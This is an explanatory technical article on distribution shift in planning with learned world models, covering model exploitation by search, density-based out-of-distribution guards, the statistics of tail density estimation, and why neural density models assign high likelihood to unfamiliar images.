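# Distribution shift in planning with learned models, and why density estimates fail where they are needed

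## What goes wrong when a planner relies on a learned model?

Many automatic controllers use a model of the system they steer to predict the results of candidate actions, then carry out the action with the best predicted result. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers mostly wrote these models by hand, as equations or simulators. Today, a neural network often learns the model from recordings of the system at work. This extends the method to systems whose equations nobody can write down, but the predictions are reliable only in the kinds of situation that the recordings contain, and a search over actions can easily lead outside them. A common protection is to train a second model on the same recordings to flag unfamiliar situations, so that the search can avoid them. However, the second model is also least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

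### States, data and planner

The notation follows *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022). At time t the system is in a state s_t, for instance the position and speed of a vehicle, and the controller takes an action a_t. The true dynamics f then determine the next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). The engineer doesn't know f, but has a fixed dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The states and actions in the dataset follow some distribution P(s,a), which depends on who or what was acting during the recording. For example, a cautious driver and a reckless one produce different P on the same road.

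A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states in the dataset. This mostly reduces errors at common states and actions. Training does little to remove errors at states and actions that rarely appear in the dataset, because those errors barely affect the average.

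When the observations are images, the dynamics model usually works on a compressed (latent) representation of them and is then usually called a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the term to an early proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They find that the term now also covers general-purpose simulators.

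A planner searches for the actions that a model predicts will score best. The score may be the sum of rewards over the next H steps or, if the goal is given as an image, the predicted distance to that goal. One widely used search procedure is the cross-entropy method. In a common configuration, it draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted scores, fits a new sampling distribution to those 30, and repeats the cycle 30 times. In model-predictive control, the planner executes the first action and then plans again from the state it actually reaches. In many benchmarks, the planner executes a longer part of the plan before replanning.

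### Why planning changes the inputs

The planner tries actions that differ from those in its model's training data, and the difference is measurable before the search begins. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie et al., 2026) studies Push-T, a standard simulated task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a goal position. In the training data, consecutive actions are similar (their correlation is 0.87), and 79% of the variance lies in the averages over blocks of five actions. The standard planner draws each action independently, so only 20% of its variance lies in those averages, and its candidate action sequences are much jerkier than those in the data.

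*Skill-JEPA* (2026) calls this gap sampling-prior mismatch and bounds its effect for a single prediction step. The model's error on the planner's first candidates is at most its error on the training data, plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the two distributions. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner refines its candidates towards higher scores. Some designs narrow the gap, but do not eliminate it, by sampling near recorded behaviour. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) draws its candidates around the action of an existing policy, because implausible actions push the world model off its training distribution and produce errors that the search can exploit.

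Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. It has two forms, which need different remedies.

In one form of distribution shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the dynamics f stay the same but the system reaches an unfamiliar state and action, where P is low. The planner's own choices can cause this, and so can a change in the surroundings, such as a new background in a camera image. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shift caused by optimization from shift caused by the environment.

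In the other form, concept shift, the inputs look familiar but the dynamics have changed. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) formally defines it as a shift in which the states, the actions and the way observations arise stay the same between training and use, but the distribution of the next state differs for at least one state and action.

### Model exploitation

Suppose a delivery firm logs its vans' trips on dry valley roads and trains a network on the logs to predict how steering, throttle and brakes change a van's position and speed. A mountain pass also leads to the depot, but it is icy all year and the drivers never use it. The model predicts a journey of 30 minutes by the valley road, which is about right. It predicts 18 minutes by the pass, because it was trained only on dry roads and predicts the van's motion as if the pass had the same grip. The planner chooses the pass because the predicted time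 is shorter, and the van slides off the road at the first bend.

Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. This can happen even if the model is not optimistic overall. Suppose the model underestimates the journey time on half of the untried routes and overestimates it on the other half. The planner will still tend to choose an underestimated route, since those have the shortest predicted times. Replanning helps if the planner can still correct its course after the first action, which may not be possible on ice.

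On the pass, the input is unfamiliar but the dynamics are unchanged. After a night of frost, the dynamics of the valley road change: every position and speed on it still appears in the logs, but the brakes no longer work as they did when the logs were recorded. The form of shift depends on what the state contains. If the state included road temperature, the frosty valley road would also be an unfamiliar input.

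Exploitation has also been measured directly in released world models. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the planner's current plan after every round of search and compared the predicted cost with the real one. One of their tasks, Wall, asks an agent to pass through a door between two rooms. With the world model DINO-WM, success on 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the standard 30 rounds, even after success began to decline. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, this loss ranged from zero to 68%, and it was at least 14% in seven of them.

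Replanning recovered some of the lost performance in these experiments. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it raised success from 64% to 70%. On Wall, success rose much more, to 88%, but the replanning protocol for that task also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate.

A planner can fail without exploiting its model's errors, because the search may miss a good plan that the model would have rated highly. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of failure by scoring a known solution with the planner's cost function. If the known solution scores better than everything the planner tried, the search was at fault; otherwise the scoring was. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. In one case the model predicted that an action would open a door, but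 the door stayed half open. The cost function was sound when applied to the outcomes that really occurred, separating successes from failures with a score of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but it scored 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions.

### A test of current world models on Push-T

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested how much shift current world models tolerate on Push-T, using *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for such comparisons. They took start and goal positions from four sources, each further from the training data than the last: the expert demonstrations used in training, held-out expert demonstrations, trajectories of a random policy, and random trajectories in scenes with altered colours, shapes, sizes and other features. Each goal lay 25 steps after its start in the same recording, so every goal was reachable. They ran 256 trajectories at each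 level and compared the model's prediction error on successful plans with its error on failed ones.

Prediction error rose with the shift, but it was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. For both models compared, LeWM and PLDM, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped at every level of shift, even the most extreme, so the average prediction error alone could not have shown which plans would fail.

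The success rates themselves fell steeply.

| World model | Expert data | Random-policy data | Random-policy data, canvas recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94% | 50.8% | 6% |
| PLDM | 78% | 50.8% | 6% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 20% | 10% |

Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, more than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure. The overlap is good evidence that error size matters less. An average over a whole trajectory can hide the one mistake that matters, and a planner depends on the model's ranking of candidate actions more than on its average accuracy. The move to random-policy data is weaker evidence that unfamiliar inputs are the main cause, because it also changes the start and goal positions, some of which may be harder. Recolouring the canvas is cleaner evidence because it leaves the physics of the task unchanged, and LeWM's success rate still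 fell from 50.8% to 6%.

The search itself also often fails on Push-T. When Yin and colleagues changed only how the planner draws its candidates, failures dropped from 65 to 43 in 396 episodes, so the released planner accounts for at least 34% of the original failures. This share may include some exploitation of model errors, because they also count a plan that the model overrates as a search error if another planner avoids it. Jia and colleagues likewise attribute most Push-T failures to search, and Tian and colleagues found that longer search lost at most 8% of solved Push-T problems. Still, weak search cannot easily explain a collapse caused by a change of colour when the planner is unchanged.

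These tests impose the shift from outside. The closest evidence in the same work on shift caused by the controller's own choices comes from TD-MPC2, which learns a policy along with its model. It succeeded in 12% of cases when trained only on the fixed Push-T dataset. A projection of its latent states shows its trajectories drifting quickly away from the expert data, and Maes and colleagues conjecture that the unfamiliar actions cause its predictor to make errors. The same implementation performed well on other tasks where it could collect new data as it learned, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

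### The density guard and its circularity

The obvious remedy for trouble with unfamiliar inputs is to forbid them. Kang and colleagues call a state and action in-distribution if their density P(s,a) under the training data is at least a chosen threshold c, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Since P is unknown, a learned density model estimates it, and the planner searches only among actions whose estimated density is at least c. A high threshold keeps the planner close to recorded behaviour and may leave it unable to do the task, while a low one gives it more room to exploit the dynamics model's errors. Even if each step passes this check, a permitted action can lead to a state with no permitted actions. Lyapunov density models are meant to prevent this.

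A popular alternative to the density model is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models. It is used to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the system. Existing methods subtract the disagreement from the predicted reward or, where it is high, end the imagined trajectory or reject the action.

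The difficulty with both guards is that they learn from the data whose limits they are meant to mark. In the van example, the log has no entries from the pass, so the density model's value there depends entirely on how the fitted function extends beyond the valley roads. Density estimates are poorly constrained where samples are scarce, which is where the planner needs them. The two models may also make errors in the same places. If the pass resembles a valley road in the features that both models use, that resemblance can lead the dynamics model to predict dry grip and the density model to rate the pass as familiar. Engineers call this common-mode failure, when one cause disables a component and its backup together, and Wang and colleagues list it as a risk of systems in which predictor and evaluator share data and representations.

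Kang and colleagues, who propose such a guard, note that learning their constraint depends on data and may itself suffer from distribution shift. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) concerns a safety filter, which allows proposed actions it classifies as safe and replaces others with a fallback. Because the filter relies on an imperfect learned dynamics model, the paper calls for a way to detect when the filter has become unreliable.

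Guards may still be useful despite this circularity, because a guard has an easier task than the model it protects. It only has to detect that the logs contain nothing like the pass, not predict what a van does on ice. Whether learned estimators can do this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a state of four numbers and a camera image.

Even a perfect density model would leave some errors in place. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that being in-distribution does not guarantee an accurate model, and adopt the condition because it is simple and widely used. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the released dataset, which had plentiful data but faulty position labels. The model had learned from these labels to underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent. Restricting every action to the range of the training data lowered the share of lost problems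 only from 52% to 37%, whereas retraining on corrected labels lowered it to 5%. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue on similar grounds that a monitor should be judged by how many incorrect predictions it discards, since good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

Changed dynamics are harder to detect, since a density model won't flag an input that looks familiar. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) made the floor slippery partway through a run of Push-T in simulation. The error in the block's predicted position rose 2.8-fold, while the disagreement among three world models fell by about a quarter. A change of lighting, which didn't alter the physics, raised the disagreement by 13%. The ensemble was small and its members had received only about 5% of the released model's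 training steps, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the direction of both changes is what one would expect if disagreement depends on how familiar the inputs look.

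## Why is a density estimate least accurate where data are scarce?

One can estimate how common a region of states and actions is by counting how many of the n recorded samples fall in it and dividing by n. If the region has probability mass p and the samples are independent, the count has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1−p)), so the relative error of the estimate is √((1−p)/(np)). For small p, this is approximately 1/√(np), so the error grows as the expected number of samples in the region, np, falls. With 10,000 samples, the relative error is about 10% when p = 0.01 and about 100% when p = 0.0001.

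| True mass p | Expected samples | Relative error | Chance of no sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | practically zero |
| 0.001 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |

An empty region may still have some probability. A region with probability 0.0003 stays empty in 5% of datasets of 10,000 independent samples, so finding no samples there suggests that its probability p is below about 0.0003, but doesn't distinguish 0.0001 from 0.0000001. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for estimating how often a generative model produces a rare event. For a fixed relative error, the number of samples must grow in proportion to 1/p. Estimates from recordings of a moving system are less accurate than the table suggests, because consecutive entries resemble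 each other and 10,000 of them contain fewer than 10,000 independent samples.

### The total mass of what the data lack

Nobody can estimate the probability of one particular thing that is absent from the data, but the total probability of all absent things, called the missing mass, can be estimated. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of kinds of item that appear exactly once by the number of samples. If one sample is set aside, its kind is missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once, so the share of such samples approximates the chance that the next sample will be of a new kind. If a firm sorts 10,000 log entries from its vans into cells of position, speed and steering angle, and 300 cells hold exactly one entry, the estimated missing mass is 3%.

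*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the Good–Turing estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, and proves that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/n. For 10,000 samples, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.8 and 0.5 percentage points. Relative accuracy is harder to guarantee. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator's ratio to the true missing mass tends to one for every distribution. If the probabilities of rare items fall off as a power law, however, the Good–Turing estimate does converge in relative terms, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that its rate of convergence is essentially the best possible.

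This estimate of missing mass is of little use to a planner's guard. A missing mass of 3% may lie mostly in one unvisited cell or be spread over a million. The estimate also applies to new data recorded in the same way as the old, whereas a planner chooses its inputs by their predicted score. It also depends on how finely the data are divided into cells. At full measurement precision, every log entry is unique, so the estimate is 100%. To estimate the density at a single point, an estimator has to use nearby samples as evidence.

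### Kernel estimates

The kernel density estimator does this by placing a small bump on every sample and adding up the bumps. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, writes it as

p̂(x) = (1/(n h^d)) Σ K((x − X_i)/h).

Here x is a point in d dimensions (for a planner, a state and action together), the X_i are the n samples, K is the shape of the bump and the bandwidth h is its width. The error has two parts, bias and noise. The bias is about (h²/2) σ_K² ∇²p(x), where ∇²p(x), the sum of the second derivatives, measures how the density curves. Smoothing therefore lowers peaks and raises tails. The noise has a typical size of √(μ_K p(x)/(n h^d)). The constants σ_K and μ_K depend only on the shape of the bump. A wider bump reduces the noise but increases the bias.

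Where the density is 100 times lower, the noise is 10 times smaller in absolute terms but 10 times larger as a fraction of the density. Dividing the noise by p(x) gives a relative error of √(μ_K/(n h^d p(x))), which grows as 1/√p(x) as the density falls. This is the counting formula again, since n h^d p(x) is roughly the number of samples within reach of x.

These formulas assume that enough samples lie near the point being estimated, and far out in the tail that assumption fails. With 1,000 samples from a standard normal distribution, a Gaussian bump and a bandwidth of 0.3 (close to the usual rule for this sample size), the estimate at five standard deviations is 2.7 times too high when averaged over all possible datasets. In a typical dataset, however, the largest sample lies near 3.2, six bandwidths away, and the estimate is tens of thousands of times too low. A few rare datasets with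 a sample close to 5 pull the average up. An estimate that is too low makes a guard more cautious, because the guard then rejects the action. Estimates from neural density models don't necessarily fall to zero away from the data, and on images they can be too high.

In many dimensions, a few samples can dominate a kernel density estimate even at ordinary points. Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, let the number of samples n and the dimension d grow together with (log n)/d fixed. They find a critical bandwidth below which the nearest few samples contribute almost all of the kernel sum. In one of their examples, with 164 samples from a 51-dimensional Gaussian, the bandwidth with the lowest mean squared error is close to 0.9, below the critical value of about 1.37. Below the critical value, the estimate depends almost entirely on the distance to the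 nearest recorded point. That distance may still help identify unfamiliar points, but it is a poor measure of density.

### Why a threshold test depends on the log-density error

A density guard with threshold c accepts x if log p̂(x) ≥ log c. Its reliability therefore depends on the log-density error, the gap between log p̂(x) and log p(x). If this gap is never more than ε_p, every accepted x has a true density of at least c·e^(−ε_p). The true density may be about 10% below the threshold when ε_p = 0.1, and about 90% below when ε_p = 2.3. To guarantee a true density of at least c, the planner must require an estimate of at least c·e^(ε_p), and so reject some familiar actions.

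A bound on the absolute error would also suffice if it were small compared with the threshold c. Such bounds exist, and Chen notes that controlling the largest absolute error anywhere, instead of the error at one point, increases the random part of the error by a factor of only about √(log n). But a planner that must do more than repeat common behaviour needs a low threshold, and an absolute error of 0.001, though negligible for a threshold of 0.1, is too large for one of 0.0001.

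In the main version of their analysis, Kang and colleagues assume that one ε_p holds for all states and actions, but they allow the error that the dynamics model causes in predicted reward to grow as 1/√P(s,a). When density is estimated by counting, its relative error grows at the same rate, so a constant ε_p is a strong assumption unless the density has a lower limit. An appendix replaces this assumption with a bound that holds with high probability. In their experiments with a simulated hopping robot and a lunar lander, they assigned low densities by hand to the points where an episode ended early, to make training more robust. This gave the guard information about failures that the density fit alone didn't supply.

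### How much data does more accuracy take?

Statisticians measure the difficulty of an estimation problem by its minimax rate, the rate at which the best possible estimator's worst-case error falls as the sample size n grows. Here the worst case is over all densities with a given smoothness β, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. A kernel estimate with bandwidth h in d dimensions has bias of order h^β and noise of order 1/√(n h^d). Setting these equal gives h of order n^(−1/(2β+d)) and an error of order n^(−β/(2β+d)), which is the minimax rate.

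Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2+d/β) times as much data. With β = 2, the factor is 8 in two dimensions and about 700 in 15. The hopping robot that Kang and colleagues used has 15 dimensions, 12 for state and 3 for action. Their dataset had 8.5 million transitions, so halving the error at this rate would take about 6 billion. Leaving constants aside, 8.5 million samples in 15 dimensions give about the same error as 150 samples in two.

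Density estimation may be easier on real data than in the worst case. A robot's joints move together, so its states may lie close to a surface with far fewer than 15 dimensions. A smoother density also takes less data to estimate. With β = 15, halving the error in 15 dimensions would again take only 8 times the data. The shape of the space can also make estimation harder. In *A minimax theory for pointwise density estimation on geometrically complex domains*, Bertin and Klutchnikoff (2026) prove rates for every positive smoothness on domains where the volume around the estimation point grows polynomially with distance and polynomials satisfy a stability condition. On a domain that narrows to an exponentially thin cusp, even the best estimator's error falls only logarithmically with n.

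The usual error rate for density estimates is the same at every point, whatever the density there. Patschkowski and Rohde (2014), in *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery*, worked out how the best possible error depends on the density at the point. For n samples in d dimensions, smoothness β up to 2 and a density of δ, the error is of the order of the smaller of δ and (δ/n)^(β/(2β+d)). The absolute error therefore falls as the density falls, which the usual rate does not show. The relative error still rises. In 15 dimensions with β = 2, it rises nearly eightfold for each tenfold drop in density, compared with about threefold from counting noise at a fixed bandwidth. The difference comes from bias, since the smoothness assumption allows as much curvature in thin regions as in dense ones.

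Below a density of about n^(−β/(β+d)), the best possible error is of the same order as the density itself. An estimator that always returns zero then does as well as any other by absolute error, although its log-density error is infinite. With 8.5 million samples, β = 2 and all constants set to one, this cut-off is about 0.0003 in two dimensions and 0.15 in fifteen. A guard with a threshold well above the cut-off can treat regions below the cut-off as empty and reject them. If the threshold is lower, the data aren't sufficient to distinguish densities above it from those below it.

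Patschkowski and Rohde's estimator comes close to the best rate above the cut-off by narrowing the bandwidth where the density is low, and it needs no advance knowledge of where that is. They also prove that no estimator can fully match the best rate below the cut-off unless it is given the smoothness of the density.

### How training weights the errors

Most neural density models learn by maximum likelihood: training raises the average log-density that the model gives to the recorded samples. Errors in rare regions hardly affect this average. Suppose a region's true mass is 0.0001 and a model gives it 0.01, with everything else in the right proportions. The expected cost per sample is

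0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.01) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.99) ≈ 0.0095 nats,

where a nat is the unit of natural logarithms. A Gaussian model whose mean is off by 0.14 standard deviations costs about the same. Almost the whole cost arises outside the region, where the model has 1% less mass to distribute.

Over 10,000 samples the loss in log-likelihood totals 95 nats, enough for a flexible model to correct the error if the optimizer finds the correction. But the loss shrinks as the misplaced mass does. If the true mass is 0.000001 and the model gives the region 0.0001, also a hundredfold error, the loss over the whole dataset is 0.9 nats, too little to tell from chance. In high dimensions a small mass can also produce a high density. A 15-dimensional cube with sides of 0.3 has a volume of about 0.000000014, so a model can put a density of 1,000 there, enough to pass almost any threshold, and lose only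 about 0.000014 nats per sample.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives an extreme example, due to van den Oord and Dambre, of a mixture that assigns 1% of its probability mass to an excellent image model and 99% to white noise. The mixture's log-likelihood for a real image is at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats, lower than the original model's, whereas different models' log-likelihoods on small 32-by-32 images can differ by thousands of nats.

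Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, usually learn the score, the gradient of the log-density. Their training also averages the error over the data. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), an early paper on the method, gives an example with a two-peaked density, where the learned score was reliable only near the peaks. *Simulation-based Inference via Langevin Dynamics with Score Matching* (2025) tested a network on a problem with a known answer, inferring a coin's bias from 100 tosses, and found that the network's error rose substantially for biases that were rare in its training simulations.

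To measure the effect when data are plentiful, Subedi and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture of seven Gaussians, using fresh samples at every step, about 164 million in all. They compared the probability that a sample exceeds a high threshold under the model with the exact value.

| True tail probability | Model's excess |
|---|---|
| 0.0069 | 3.7% |
| 0.0013 | 8.1% |
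| 0.00016 | 15.3% |
| 0.000014 | 22.9% |

Even the rarest event had about 2,300 training samples, which would give a counting error of 2%. Scarcity alone can't explain an excess of 23%, so the weighting of the loss and the limits of the network probably account for most of it. In two dimensions and with almost unlimited data, the tail problem is real but mild, because 23% is a log-density error of only about 0.2, which many thresholds could tolerate.

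Recent theory guarantees that diffusion models sample well, but not that they are accurate in the tails. According to a survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), one of the main early results required the density to stay above a positive minimum, and later work removed that condition. The later proofs do this by preventing errors in low-density regions from harming sampling. The estimator in *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models* (2024) sets the score to zero wherever the estimated density is too low. *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* (2025) controls the estimate where the density exceeds a cut-off proportional to (log n)/n, and uses the tiny density elsewhere to bound the contribution of the remaining region. For heavy-tailed data, *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026) proves lower bounds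 on the score error, again as an average weighted by density. This weighting suits a sampler, which rarely visits low-density regions, but a planner may visit them often.

### What assumptions about the tail buy

Counting estimates each region separately, but if a model has the right mathematical form, samples near the centre also help estimate the tail. Suppose the data are Gaussian with a known mean, and one estimates the variance from n = 1,000 samples. At z standard deviations from the mean, the typical error in the log density is about (|z² − 1|/2) × √(2/n). This is 0.02 at the mean and 0.5 at five standard deviations, where the estimated density is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7. Only about one sample in 1.7 million lies at least that far from the mean, so counting would need about 6 million samples to estimate the probability of that region with similar relative accuracy.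 Even with the right form, the model's error grows with distance, reaching 2.2 at ten standard deviations, a factor of nine in the density.

This accuracy depends on the data being Gaussian. If they instead follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance understates the density at five standard deviations by a factor of about 400. More data won't reduce that error while the model stays Gaussian. The samples that could reveal the error come mostly from the tail, where there are few.

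A weaker assumption specifies only the general type of tail. This constrains ratios directly, whereas smoothness limits how sharply the density bends in absolute terms and leaves ratios almost unconstrained where the density is near zero. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) describes extreme samples by their direction and distance from the centre, and extrapolates the distance with a formula from extreme-value theory. For tails that fall off roughly as a power law, the relative error of the resulting density approaches zero throughout the extreme region. For a class of lighter tails, the density converges in a weaker, logarithmic sense. The proof assumes that the distribution of directions among extreme samples is known. This is a strong assumption for planning, where it is often unclear whether anyone has gone in a given direction at all, as with vans that have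 never taken the mountain pass.

Networks may also extrapolate well without an explicit tail assumption. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained a network on 100 samples from a 20-dimensional Gaussian. Near the training samples, the learned score came to match the score of the finite dataset. Away from them, where training gave the network no direct targets, it moved towards the true score. So sparse data don't always lead to a wrong answer. However, the true score of a Gaussian is a linear function of position, which is about the easiest kind to extend beyond the data. The densities that robots and vehicles produce are unlikely to be so simple.

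## Do neural density models recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Neural density models often fail to recognise unfamiliar images. In 2018, researchers found that several kinds of neural density model gave higher likelihoods to images from an unrelated dataset than to images like those in training. A guard with a density threshold would have accepted the unrelated images more readily than the familiar ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause, which matters for planning because more data would fix only some of the proposed causes.

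### How a normalising flow computes a likelihood

A normalising flow is a neural network f that turns an input x into a vector z of the same length and has an exact inverse. Training pushes the z-vectors of the data towards a standard Gaussian, whose density p_z has a simple formula. The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term accounts for stretching. If f doubles distances around x in one dimension, a short interval there maps to one twice as long and receives twice the probability, so the density at x doubles. For a general network with thousands of inputs, this determinant would take a lot of computation. Flows therefore have layers that leave half of the numbers unchanged and use that half to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The log-determinant of such a layer is the sum of the logarithms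 of the scales. The result is exact, so approximation error can't explain a strange likelihood.

### The 2018 finding

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also trained it on FashionMNIST (clothing) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits). They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

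| Training data | Held-out images of the same kind | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Summed over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10-sized image, the average log-likelihood of the house-number images was about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats, higher than that of the held-out photographs. An error of only 2.3 nats is enough to make a guard accept points whose true density is a tenth of its threshold. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so outliers didn't cause the gap. The effect did not occur in reverse, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

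The same failure occurred in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in a variational autoencoder, which generates an image from a compressed code. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result. Yet images generated by the CIFAR-10 model never looked like house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so its images cluster nearer the middle of the distribution, where a density with a single peak is highest. For flows that stretch all inputs equally, a second-order approximation predicts the gap in likelihood whatever the network's parameters. As a check, they reduced the contrast of images, moving the pixels towards mid-grey, and found that the likelihood rose.

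### High density with almost no probability

A model can give an input a high density and still almost never generate anything like it, because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the log-density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. For a random sample, ‖x‖² has mean 1,000 and standard deviation about 45, so the log-density is about 500 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √1,000 ≈ 32 from the centre. At half that distance, the density is about 10^163 times higher than in the shell, but a ball of that radius has about 10^301 times less volume than one that reaches the shell, so the chance that a sample lands inside the smaller ball is below 10^−138.

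Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that images of house numbers (SVHN) can have high density under a CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set, the set of inputs whose log-likelihood is close to the average. Samples from the model nearly always fall in this set. Their test flags a batch of inputs when its mean log-likelihood is too far above or below the training average. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten.

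The test fails when unfamiliar inputs get about the same likelihoods as familiar ones. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a dataset of letters. The test is also awkward to use in planning because it relies on batches, while a planner has to judge individual states and actions. The successive states of a plan are a poor substitute for a batch because they are not independent samples.

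Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If 1,000 biased coins each land heads with probability 75%, the most probable sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 750 heads, so it excludes this one. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore no reason to call all heads an anomaly.

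Some researchers blame estimation error when a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Sampling from the true CIFAR-10 distribution should never produce a house number, so the true density there should be zero and the model is wrong. Misplacing a small amount of probability barely raises the training loss, but it can be enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a million possible images, and a model moves 1% of the probability onto 10,000 wrong ones. Each wrong image then has probability 0.000001 and each right one 0.00000099, so the model ranks every wrong image above every right one. With only 100 wrong images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to reverse the ranking, and it raises the training loss by about 0.0001 nats per sample.

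*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains where such small volumes come from. Natural images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and simple images lie near surfaces with fewer dimensions still. In the paper's three-dimensional illustration, a model puts most of its probability on a thin sheet and a small share δ on a thin thread. If both have length scale σ and thickness ε, the thread has the higher density whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.000001 and ε = 0.0000001, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a million lands on it. This also explains why a model trained on simple images does not give higher densities to a set of more complex ones. That would take a lot of probability, and the model would then generate such images.

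To test the idea, they used the model itself to estimate the local dimension around each image. They flagged images with a low likelihood, and also those with a high likelihood but a low dimension. Detectors are usually measured by the chance that they rate a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, this chance rose from 0.063 with likelihood alone to 0.936. When the test images were photographs of celebrities, it rose only from 0.391 to 0.655.

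Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause, because a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods than its own generated images, for which the model's density is correct by definition. This shows that high density and good generation can coexist, as Zhang and colleagues also maintain, but not that the density on the digits is right for the real data. The two accounts are compatible, because low dimension keeps the volume small, and an error in the density over a small volume has little effect on the model's overall fit.

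### Why simple images benefit

Errors that barely affect the training loss could occur on any unfamiliar images, so something else must explain why they occur on house numbers. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that the models mostly give higher likelihoods to simpler images. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between an image's likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 and its size after lossless compression was below −0.9. The compressed size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood did.

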